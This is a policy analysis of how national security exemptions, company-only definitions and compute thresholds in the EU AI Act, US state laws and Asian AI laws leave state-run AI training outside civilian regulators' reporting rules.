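# National security exemptions and state AI training outside domestic oversight

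## How laws make AI training visible to regulators

A national security exemption in AI regulation is any feature of a law that keeps military, intelligence or national security work outside the rules requiring AI developers to report to a civilian authority. Some exemptions are explicit, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act for military, defence and national security purposes. Others arise because the drafters had companies in mind and wrote rules that cover only companies. In both cases, a government that trains a large model for its own purposes, or pays a contractor to do so, may not have to report this to its own regulators. How much regulators miss as a result depends on what the rules require of other developers. Those rules are few and recent, and most depend on the amount of computation used.

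### Training runs and FLOP

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. The computer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. Later rounds of computation that substantially change an existing model, such as fine-tuning on specialised data, are also training runs.

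A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the standard estimate C = 6ND, where C is the size of the run in FLOP, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and took 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP to train, which implies about 16 trillion word fragments.

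Legislators care about what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone build a biological weapon, but a developer learns that only after training. It can calculate the FLOP in advance from its plans for hardware and data. A compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which duties begin, is also easy to apply. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, accept that developers need a clear line but doubt that this is the right one. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs can reproduce much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the FLOP, and newer designs need fewer operations for the same result. A developer might also stop just below the threshold. Their criticism is sound if the threshold is supposed to measure danger. It has less force if the threshold only decides who must report, because a regulator that receives a report can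 look further. The EU Act also lets the Commission add models below the threshold and lets developers argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk.

A 90-day training run needs about 3,200 chips to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about 32,000 to reach the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the American state laws. These estimates assume that each chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, but averages 40% of that speed because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip does 10^15 x 0.4 x 7.8 x 10^6, or about 3.1 x 10^21 FLOP.

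Rahman cites 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimates by the research group Epoch AI of 2.1 x 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6.6 x 10^25 for GPT-5. These figures place DeepSeek-V3 below both the European and American thresholds, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 between them. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP in 2026, and gives projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

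### Who has to report

A civilian reporting rule can apply to the developer, the owner of the computing cluster, or the cloud company that rents the cluster out. The developer knows what it is training and why. The cluster's owner may know only that the machines are in use, but Rahman notes that a cluster is hard to hide because of its power consumption and its physical footprint, which satellites can photograph. Distributed training, which splits one run among separate sites, makes detection harder. A cloud company knows who pays, and a customer-identification rule requires it to verify customers' identities and report some of them to the government.

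As of December 2026, the main laws in force or about to take effect place their duties on developers. Under the EU AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose AI model meets the test for systemic risk has two weeks to notify the European Commission. In the United States, the duties come from three states, starting with California's SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses a revenue test. Earlier summaries, such as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), give the original test of $100 million in computing costs. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that, unlike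 the other two, requires independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Threshold | Main duties on developers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model for safety and test it by simulated attack | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | January 2026 |
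| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning; heavier duties above $500 million | Publish as in California; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent; send quarterly summaries of risk from internal use; file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million | Disclose safety practices; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent; undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |

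The Illinois deadlines come from a summary by the software vendor Carahsoft, a weaker source than the statute. The Act's general design is clear, since Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Act as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws.

Little of what New York's Act requires developers to disclose concerns the training run itself. The disclosure statement gives the developer's name, addresses, owners and contacts, but not what it is training. The developer must publish a report when it deploys a model, which the Act defines as making it available to a third party, and must report incidents after they happen. If a large developer trains a model, keeps it in-house and has no incident, the state learns about the model only through the developer's quarterly summaries of internal risk. An intelligence agency would normally keep its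 models in-house too, so even a law that covered the agency would reveal fairly little unless it also required notice of the training run.

### The federal duty of 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly required such notice. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covered all three points (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing or intending to develop powerful "dual-use foundation models" had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. The provisional threshold was 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total power. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report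 foreign customers who trained large models.

The threshold for clusters was 10^20 FLOP per second in a single data centre, which equals 100,000 of the chips in the example above. A developer could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days with 32,000 chips, without owning a reportable cluster. The cluster duty applied to sites able to finish such a run in about a month, so runs on smaller clusters had to be reported under the developer's duty.

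Commerce first sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information about the industries that supply national defence. Boak (2024) covered the start of reporting in the press article *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. On 29 January, Commerce proposed the cloud rule. According to Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024), it would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and the people behind them. The rule did not target domestic customers, including government departments.

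In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the one-off survey a recurring requirement. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required every "covered U.S. person" to notify the department each quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it had under way or planned within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer questions from Commerce. The proposal also dropped the condition that a cluster be in one building, and instead covered machines connected by links faster than 300 gigabits per second. Commerce thought that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds at the time.

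I doubt that Commerce meant its proposed definition of a covered US person to include federal agencies. The definition covered American citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the country, and any "entity" organised under American law, with "organizations, companies, and corporations" as the examples. A literal reader could count the Department of Defense as such an entity, because Congress created it by statute. My main reason for doubt is that the regulations the proposal would have amended already define "person", one section away, in terms that expressly include the Government of the United States and its departments and agencies (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal rules). Commerce left that wording out of its new definition.

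The underlying statute also supports the view that the proposal excluded federal agencies, though less firmly. The Defense Production Act's definition of "person" in the U.S. Code mentions state and local governments but not federal ones. Yet Commerce had included federal agencies in its existing regulation under the Act, so it evidently did not think the omission prevented it from covering them. The better reading is that agencies were outside the proposal because nobody wrote them in, and no court or official ever had to settle the point.

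A contractor training a model for the armed forces is plainly an entity organised under American law, and the proposal had no exclusion for defence work. On paper, Commerce would therefore have heard about a state training run in a contractor's data centre, but probably not about the same run in the agency's own.

None of this took effect. The policy database AGORA still listed the proposal as unfinished in mid-November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and the Trump administration rescinded the executive order in January 2025.

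Federal policy has since changed again, and its current form is unclear. An executive order of 2026 invited developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and explicitly created no licensing requirement, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Trump’s New AI EO*. By October the framework under the order was still unpublished, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not tell which models it covered. The news aggregator AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that on 9 October the administration required all AI companies to report security incidents. This duty is much narrower than the 2023 one, which required companies to report what they planned to train. For computing abroad, Commerce has turned to export controls. The interim rule that BIS (2026) announced in November restricts remote access to advanced American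 chips through data centres in third countries.

### Who might be watching

The European Commission, the Commerce Department and New York's Department of Financial Services are civilian regulators that learn of a training run only if a law requires someone to file a report on it.

An inspector general inside a defence ministry, or a legislature's intelligence committee, can hold security clearances and may learn a great deal about a secret programme that it cannot discuss in public. A foreign state has no right to another country's domestic filings, so it relies on its own intelligence or on a treaty verifier, which is a foreign state or international body that checks whether a country keeps an agreement. No treaty limits training runs, but Rahman describes a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues that would ban initial training above 10^24 FLOP, monitor it from 10^22, and register every cluster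 more powerful than 16 H100 chips.

An exemption from one kind of oversight need not apply to the others. A ministry with no duties to the civilian regulator may still have to answer to a parliamentary committee, and rival states can see its data centre on satellite images regardless of domestic law. The civilian regulator has no such independent view, so whether it can see state training programmes at all depends on the wording of the law that empowers it.

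## Exclusion by purpose, by actor and by activity

A civilian reporting rule has to specify who must report and which activities trigger the duty. It may also exempt work done for certain purposes. A state training programme can fall outside the rule on any of these grounds.

A purpose exclusion exempts work because of what it is for, usually defence or national security, so the same body would have to report if it trained the same model for a civilian reason. An actor exclusion arises where the rule binds only certain kinds of people or organisations, typically companies, so a company would have to report the same run. An activity exclusion arises where the rule covers something other than training, such as selling a model or making it available to the public, so the programme would come under the rule if it took that further step.

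Purpose exclusions are nearly always explicit, because legislators have to decide to add them. Actor and activity exclusions more often follow from definitions whose drafters were not thinking about the armed forces. For example, President Biden's 2023 order bound only companies, and New York's RAISE Act requires a published report only when a model goes to a third party. A law can also combine different kinds of exclusion. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) examines exemptions in the EU AI Act that include military work, which is a purpose, and research, which is closer to an activity.

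One exclusion is enough to keep a programme outside a law, so repealing a different one may not bring it in. Suppose a law binds only companies and also exempts defence work. Repealing the defence exemption would extend the law to the defence ministry's contractors but not to the ministry's own training runs, because the ministry is not a company.

### Waivers and classified reports

A waiver is an official's decision to release a particular body from a duty. It needs a request and a decision, which normally leave a record, and the official can refuse or attach conditions or an expiry date. An agency does not have to apply for an exclusion and may never have to tell anyone it is relying on one. How much a civilian regulator learns about a waiver depends on who grants it. If a defence minister can grant one to their own department, the regulator may know no more than it would under an exclusion,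 though a parliamentary committee could ask for a list of waivers.

With a classified report, the duty applies in full. The agency tells the regulator about the training run and the regulator keeps the information secret, which requires cleared staff and secure storage. Vietnam's AI law contains a related provision, according to the government translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Article 8 sets up a national portal for notices about AI systems and a database of those systems, and requires that any disclosure or sharing of their data protect state secrets. The science ministry could therefore hold a notice and withhold part of it from the public. This shows that a register can contain unpublished information, although the law exempts purely military work and so does not require the armed forces to file secret reports.

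Someone outside government usually cannot tell an exclusion, a secret waiver and a classified report apart, because none of them leaves a public record. The civilian regulator can be sure of knowing about a training run only when there is a classified report.

### Four cases

Three simplified laws, each with one exclusion and no compute threshold, differ in whether they cover the same programmes. The first applies to anyone who trains a model, unless the work is solely for defence. The second applies to every company that trains a model, whatever the reason. The third applies to anyone who supplies a model to somebody else, and does not cover training.

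| Case | Law exempting defence work | Law binding only companies | Law covering only supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry trains a model for itself | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| A contractor trains a model to a ministry's order | Outside | Inside | Inside if the contractor hands the model over |
| A company sells one model to civilian and military customers | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| An agency retrains a published model on secret data | Outside | Outside | Outside |

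None of the three laws applies to the ministry that trains a model for its own use. If it later lent the model to the tax office, its work would no longer be solely for defence, so the law with the defence exemption would apply. The supply law might also apply, but in some countries both departments belong to the same legal person, the state, so a court could decide that one had not supplied the model to the other. The law that covers only companies would still not apply.

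An exemption for defence work protects the contractor as well as the ministry, while an exemption for the armed forces would protect only the ministry. The companies-only law applies to the contractor, as the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal would have done. Whether the supply law applies depends on who holds the weights. A contractor that trains on its own cluster and then delivers the weights has supplied a model. If its engineers work on the ministry's machines and the ministry keeps the weights throughout, the contractor has not supplied a model, and it is unclear which of the two is training it. Vietnam's law addresses this by defining a developer partly by "direct control over the technical methodology, training data, or model parameters". Under that definition, a ministry that provides the data and keeps the weights could be a developer alongside its contractor.

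A company with both kinds of customer has to report under all three laws, because its model is not solely for defence. Its report need not mention the military customer, though, unless the law asks who the customers are. If the company trains a separate military version, the extra training is defence work, and the company is in the same position as the contractor for that part. The earlier it splits off the military version, the more of the computation falls outside the law, and a military model trained separately from the start falls outside entirely. Under a law that exempted any defence use, rather than only work solely for defence, the company would owe duties for the model when a bank used it but not when the army did.

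When an agency retrains a model whose weights anyone can download, the regulator may already know about the original run from its developer, but it does not know what the agency has made from the model. The companies-only law covers the agency if it hires a company to do the retraining, and the other two laws cover it if it passes the result to a civilian body outside the state.

A compute threshold could hide this last case from the regulator even under a law with no exclusions. If an agency retrained Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, on 100 billion word fragments (roughly the text of several hundred thousand books), the formula C = 6ND gives 6 x 4.05 x 10^11 x 10^11, or about 2.4 x 10^23 FLOP. That is less than 1% of the original run, and about 80 chips of the kind described earlier could finish it in 90 days. Counted alone, the retraining is far below every threshold for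 general-purpose models in the European and American laws. If the law adds the original run, the total is about 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, which is above 10^25 but below 10^26. The threshold applies in the same way to a company's retraining, so it is not a national security exemption, but it has the same effect on what the regulator can see.

### Evidence from twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of nineteen countries and territories and the European Union as they stood on 30 July 2026. They include Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Nigeria. The study excludes the United States and China because it covers only places that host no developer of the most advanced models. It therefore provides little evidence about the two states most likely to train very large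 models for military use.

The researchers deliberately left defence and national security rules out of their dataset. They explain that general AI laws often exempt these fields, with the EU Act as the clearest example, and that "comparable carve-outs recur across the sample". The rules that do govern military AI are frequently unpublished, so their absence from the public record "cannot be distinguished from non-existence". The researchers do not say how many of the twenty have an exemption or how each one is worded. Their remark that exemptions recur deserves some weight because they worked from the primary texts, but they made it to explain the study's scope, not as a measured result.

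Schwab and colleagues recorded a gap in civilian rules as confirmed only after searching official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, then checking the results with an outside expert. Such a search cannot find a secret directive, so a country with no public rule on military training runs may still require its armed forces to report them.

The civilian results suggest that activity exclusions are very common, although the study does not use the term. Only 22% of the provisions it recorded are legally binding. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Most duties fall on those who deploy or buy AI, or on firms that a regulator already supervises for other reasons. In most of these countries, then, a defence ministry that trains a model and keeps it would have few duties even without an exemption, and so would a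 company that did the same.

Some governments have chosen this approach openly. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) quotes India's electronics and IT ministry, which wrote in November 2025 that it planned to govern applications of AI through existing sectoral regulators "and not to regulate the underlying technology itself". A rule about AI applications in banking or medicine does not cover a training run, whoever carries it out.

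### South Korea, Vietnam and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act (also translated as the Framework Act) has applied since 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires an "AI business operator" to identify and reduce the risks of any system whose training passes a set amount of computation, and to submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and limits the duty to systems that use state-of-the-art technology and whose risks could broadly and significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Park writes that no Korean model has reached the threshold, so for now a Korean defence model of ordinary size would go unreported with or without an exemption.

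The Act has no general exclusion for state actors. Its definition of an operator includes government agencies and public institutions that do business related to the AI industry. The list of high-impact uses in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation of the Act, also includes decisions by public bodies, such as whether someone qualifies for a service. But the Act defines a development operator as someone who develops and provides AI. An agency that trains a model and keeps it to itself does not clearly provide AI, so it may fall outside Article 32 because of its activity, regardless of its purpose.

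Article 4(2) then adds an exclusion for defence and security purposes, but English accounts differ on whether a system must be both developed and used for those purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* describes the exclusion as covering systems "developed and deployed exclusively for national defense or security purposes". A summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, says "developed or used solely" for those purposes. A commercial model that only the army uses would stay inside the Act under the "and" wording, because its developer did not build it exclusively for defence, but would fall outside under the "or" wording. The same would be true of a model that an intelligence agency trained for itself and later gave to a civilian ministry.

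According to both accounts, a presidential decree must also specify the exempt AI, so a defence purpose alone is not enough. The provision works as an ordinary exclusion if the decree describes broad categories, but it is closer to a waiver if the decree names individual systems, because somebody then has to decide on each one.

Korean campaigners objected to the clause. According to APC (2025), a report on AI and human rights in Korea, legislators included it at the request of the National Intelligence Service, and the government's position was that separate legislation should cover defence and security. The report instead proposed keeping these systems within the Act and passing special laws for them where necessary. The general law would then apply until a special one replaced it, whereas the enacted version leaves a gap until the National Assembly fills it. According to MLex, legislators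 who later introduced a bill on defence AI explained that, because the Basic Act leaves out defence, there is no separate legal basis for systematically regulating the development, operation and safety management of defence AI.

Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, starts with a broader scope. Article 1 covers research and development as well as supply and use. Article 2 applies the law to Vietnamese and foreign organisations and individuals taking part in AI activities in the country, with no exception for state bodies, and the definition of a developer includes anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model. The second paragraph of Article 1 then excludes AI activities "dedicated solely to national defense, security, and cipher purposes". This exclusion applies to activities and does not mention agencies, so it covers contractors as well as ministries. A company that sells one model to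 everybody is still subject to the law, but if it fine-tunes a copy for the army alone, that work is arguably a separate activity that the law excludes. Article 1 does not require anyone to apply for the exemption, and it does not name an official to decide whether an activity qualifies.

Repealing that paragraph would still not make Vietnam's defence ministry report its training runs. Article 10 requires providers, meaning those who circulate a system or put it into use under their own name, to give notice before a medium-risk or high-risk system goes into service. Unlike its Korean counterpart, the ministry would probably count as a provider if it used its own model, so it would have to notify the science ministry of the finished system, but not of the training or of a model it trained and then shelved. Article 12 requires developers to report serious incidents, but the law defines these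 as events during a system's operation.

Japan's 2025 law imposes few duties from which a ministry would need an exemption. The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (official translation, Japanese Law Translation, 2025) has chapters on general provisions, basic measures, a national plan for AI and a strategic headquarters. Park describes the Act as relying on government guidance and cooperation, without emphasizing regulation or penalties. A Japanese company that trained a large model would not face a reporting threshold like South Korea's, so the defence ministry does not need an exemption from one.

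## What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU AI Act has an explicit national security exemption in Article 2(3) and an exclusion for research and development before release in Article 2(8). Both remain in place after the Act was amended in July 2026. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), made what its preamble calls "targeted amendments", many of them to the rules for high-risk systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows new wording elsewhere in Article 2 but none in these two paragraphs.

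### Article 2(3)

The opening subparagraph of Article 2(3) concerns who has the power to regulate. The Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law, and it does not "in any event" affect Member States' powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. This follows Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each Member State. The clause mentions no technology, so it could exempt a model or a data centre as well as a finished product. Its reach depends on what national security means. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, defined it in 2020 as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for example against terrorism. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cite later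 judgments under which road safety and the administration of justice do not count as national security.

The second subparagraph excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as somebody places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for defence, the military or national security. An AI system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a program that picks out vehicles in drone footage. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, for money or free. Putting it into service means supplying it to its first user or starting to use it oneself. The exclusion applies to any type of entity, including contractors as well as armies. The Commission gives the example of a private operator hired by an intelligence agency to run live facial recognition for intelligence gathering.

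The Act normally applies to a foreign system if its output is used in the EU. The third subparagraph exempts such a system if the output is used there only for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, if an American company analyses satellite images on a system in Virginia and sends the results to the Polish general staff, the Act does not apply to that system as long as the results serve only those purposes. The exemption has little bearing on training runs, because Article 2 does not extend the Act to general-purpose AI models based on where their output is used.

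### Mixed and later civilian use

The exemption's scope depends largely on the word "exclusively", which recital 24 explains. (Recitals are the numbered explanations in an EU law's preamble.) The Act covers a system that a company sells for both defence and civilian purposes, and the company must comply. If an army uses a civilian system, with or without changes, the Act does not cover the army's use, but the company keeps its duties. If somebody later uses a defence system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, the Act covers it and that user must make sure it complies.

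Under the Commission's guidelines, the Act applies to law enforcement, which does not count as national security, and to the EU's own security agencies, such as Europol and the border agency Frontex. A company that offers the same facial recognition system to police forces and intelligence services must therefore make the whole product comply.

Critics say the rule on later civilian use takes effect too late. According to *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi argues that by the time a military system reaches civilian users, regulators can no longer fully examine how its makers collected the data or trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replies that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are mandatory in practice.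 Both can be right, since a procurement officer checks whether a system works for the army, and a civilian regulator would check other things. Besliu also reports that no EU institution has the authority to track AI systems funded by the European Defence Fund after their projects end.

### Research and development

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service, except testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Neither paragraph mentions defence, and both apply to private companies as well as ministries. For a state training programme, Article 2(8) may matter more than the national security exclusion in Article 2(3), because training is development and a secret model may never reach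 the market.

Taken literally, Article 2(8) would free a provider from any duty until its model is released. This fits poorly with the duty to notify the European Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP. The provider has two weeks to notify once it knows that the model will pass the threshold, which may be long before release. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission also expects a provider to estimate its FLOP before a large training run begins.

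The two rules are consistent if the duty to notify depends on a plan to release the model. A company that intends to sell a model would then have to report it during training, while a body with no such plan, such as a ministry that means to keep its model secret, would not yet be a provider. This reading is an inference from the Act's definitions, and a company could abuse it by claiming that it had not decided whether to release the model.

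### Systems and models

The defence exclusions in Article 2(3) cover "AI systems", but the duties at 10^25 FLOP fall on whoever places a general-purpose AI model on the market. Under recital 97, a model becomes a system only when somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. A file of weights is therefore a model, while the program an analyst uses to query it is a system. Read literally, the exclusion for defence purposes does not cover the model.

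Earlier drafts suggest that lawmakers had an opportunity to close this gap. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a campaign paper from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, reproduces two of them. The Commission's original proposal excluded "AI systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes". A compromise text from Slovenia, which then held the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, added exclusions for national security, scientific research and research before release. All the exclusions in that text covered only systems. The final Act added "AI models" to both research exclusions but left the defence exclusion limited to systems.

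That contrast is some evidence that the omission was deliberate, but an oversight is just as plausible. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. The negotiators who added one had an obvious reason to revisit the research paragraphs, since companies were worried about their laboratories, but they may not have thought about military models.

### A ministry that trains a model for itself

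If a Member State's defence ministry trained a model with 10^26 FLOP on its own machines and let only its own analysts use it, the Act's definitions alone would mean it did not have to notify the Commission, even without the defence exclusion. The definition of a provider includes public authorities, so being part of the state does not exempt the ministry. But a public authority is a model's provider only if it also places the model on the market, which requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". The ministry keeps the weights and supplies the model to nobody.

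Under Recital 97, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The interface the ministry's analysts need to use the model makes it part of a system, and using that system in-house puts it into service. The recital makes an exception for models their owner uses for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Intelligence work often affects people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

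The Commission takes the same position in its answers to common questions. Internal use counts as placing on the market at least where it is essential for a product or service offered to others in the EU, or where it affects the rights of people there. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is unpersuaded by the argument that, because Article 2 mentions "putting into service" only for systems, a company could use a model in-house without triggering the Act. It reasons that companies generally build such models into systems, and that recital 97 then applies.

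That argument is reasonable for companies but probably fails for the ministry. Recital 97 covers the model only through the system that contains it, and Article 2(3) excludes that system from the Act if its purpose is exclusively defence. Recitals are also not binding, so they cannot create a duty that the articles lack. And if the model serves national security, the competence clause rules out any reading that would affect the state's powers. A duty to notify the European Commission of an intelligence agency's secret model would be hard to reconcile with that clause.

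The result could change with the ministry's purpose. If the ministry used the same model to screen applicants for civilian office jobs, the Act could cover the screening system, and under recital 97 it would then cover the model too. The ministry might then have to submit a notice for a model it had finished training a year earlier.

### A company that sells to ministries and to the public

The Act applies much more clearly to a company that sells the same model to ministries and to the public, because the company has placed the model on the market and having military customers does not remove any of its duties. If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the company must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. These rules bind only the provider, so a ministry that buys access has no duties under them,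 and recital 24 protects its freedom to use the product for defence.

The notice need not reveal the military use, because it only has to show that the model meets the threshold, with a FLOP estimate and an explanation of the method.

The law is less clear if the company trains the model further for the army. The Commission treats later development by the same provider, starting from the same large training run, as part of the same model. On that view, the company's duty to keep assessing risks would extend to the army's version. The company could argue that the extra training was defence work, but the Act's exclusion for defence purposes covers only AI systems, not models.

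This difficulty is greatest for a contractor that trains a model to a ministry's order and has no other customers, because delivering the weights for a fee looks like commercial supply, and so like placing a model on the market. If the contractor delivers a complete system for military use, the system is outside the Act, but the status of the model inside it is arguable. If it delivers only the weights, the defence exclusion does not literally apply, and the contractor would have to rely on the competence clause. A court might well extend the exclusion to the model, since it would be odd to exempt a weapon's software but require a report on one component of it. Until one does, the contractor's exemption is less certain than the ministry's.

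| Case | What the text settles | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| A ministry trains a model and uses it only for defence | Article 2(8) excludes the development; Article 2(3) excludes the finished system | The ministry owes no notice for the model, despite recital 97 |
| The ministry later uses the model for police work | The system comes inside the Act | The model then counts as placed on the market, and the ministry must notify |
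| A contractor supplies a model to a ministry alone | Article 2(3) excludes a complete system that serves only defence | The model itself escapes the duties at 10^25 FLOP |
| A company sells one model to ministries and to the public | The company owes every duty; the ministries' defence use is outside | The company's duties extend to a version that it trains further for the army |

### The governments' case and its critics

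Recital 24 justifies the military and national security exclusions separately. It bases the military exclusion on the particular character of national and common EU defence policy, and on the view that public international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating lethal force. It bases the national security exclusion on the treaty, which makes national security the responsibility of the Member States, on the agencies' operational needs and on the existence of specific national rules. The recital does not require a state to have such rules, so the exclusion applies equally in a country with detailed law on intelligence agencies and in one with hardly any.

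ECNL answered that the Act regulates product quality, not security policy. It argued that the Act's requirements mostly ensure that systems are accurate, robust and secure, and that unreliable systems do more harm in high-stakes work. ECNL also doubted that anyone could tell in advance which technology was exclusively for national security, citing Pegasus, spyware nominally meant for that purpose, which it said governments had also used for law enforcement and abused. The paper proposed limiting the military exclusion to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy, and keeping any national security exemption subject to EU law wherever EU law already applied. EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and other groups endorsed the proposal.

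The governments kept their exclusion and widened it to "military, defence or national security purposes". They also replaced "developed or used" with wording about placing systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, so development falls under Article 2(8) instead.

ECNL's argument is more persuasive for systems than for training runs. An intelligence agency could meet an accuracy requirement with little loss of secrecy if it checked its own compliance. But if it had to notify the Commission that it was training a model of a given size, the Commission, and anyone who broke into its files, would learn something about the state's capabilities. Anyone who wants states to report training runs needs a further argument, such as a proposal for classified reports.

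### La Quadrature du Net

In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou (2024) argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with the Court of Justice's October 2020 ruling in *La Quadrature du Net*. The case concerned national laws that required telecoms companies to retain data about their customers' communications for security purposes. Governments argued that EU law did not apply to these laws because they concerned national security. The Court disagreed and, in Vogiatzoglou's account, limited the national security exception to purely governmental activity with no private actor involved. Where a state imposes duties on companies in a field that EU law covers, EU rules apply and the Court can review the measure.

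Vogiatzoglou writes that Member States responded in 2021 by proposing a broad exception to a planned regulation on electronic privacy, covering both public and private bodies. That regulation stalled, but almost the same wording entered the AI Act in the final negotiations. The phrase "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities" removes the distinction between state and private activity that the Court had drawn. Vogiatzoglou regards the Court's case law as part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above ordinary legislation, so she concludes that the exclusion is arguably contrary to EU law.

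This probably does not show that Article 2(3) is invalid. The Court was interpreting the scope of an existing directive on electronic privacy. It held that national security did not automatically take a measure outside EU law, which means that the EU may regulate such activities, but not that every EU law must cover them. The legislature can choose a narrower scope for a new law unless the treaties or the Charter of Fundamental Rights require more. The facts also differ, because the Court's own summary describes the ruling as covering legislation that requires companies to process data, while a contractor that agrees to train a model for a fee does so voluntarily.

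*La Quadrature du Net* could still affect how a court reads the competence clause. A contractor that supplies only a model cannot easily rely on the exclusion for defence purposes, so it would have to argue that its work falls within the state's national security powers. The ruling is the obvious authority against extending that protection to a private company.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its directive on police data both exclude national security, but Vogiatzoglou reads the Court's ruling as confining those exclusions to purely governmental processing. On that reading, if an internet provider or a police force first collected the data, EU data protection law still applies once the data is in an intelligence agency's system. She concludes that data protection law covers every system except those that use no personal data, or only data about people outside the EU. The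 European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security either, although the Council of Europe's newer AI convention does contain one.

Training a large language model on web text or intercepted messages would almost certainly involve personal data, so these limits could apply to a state training programme. They would give a data protection authority grounds to ask where the data came from and whether its use was lawful. But they would not require the ministry to report the size of the training run, and an authority that does not know about the run is unlikely to ask.

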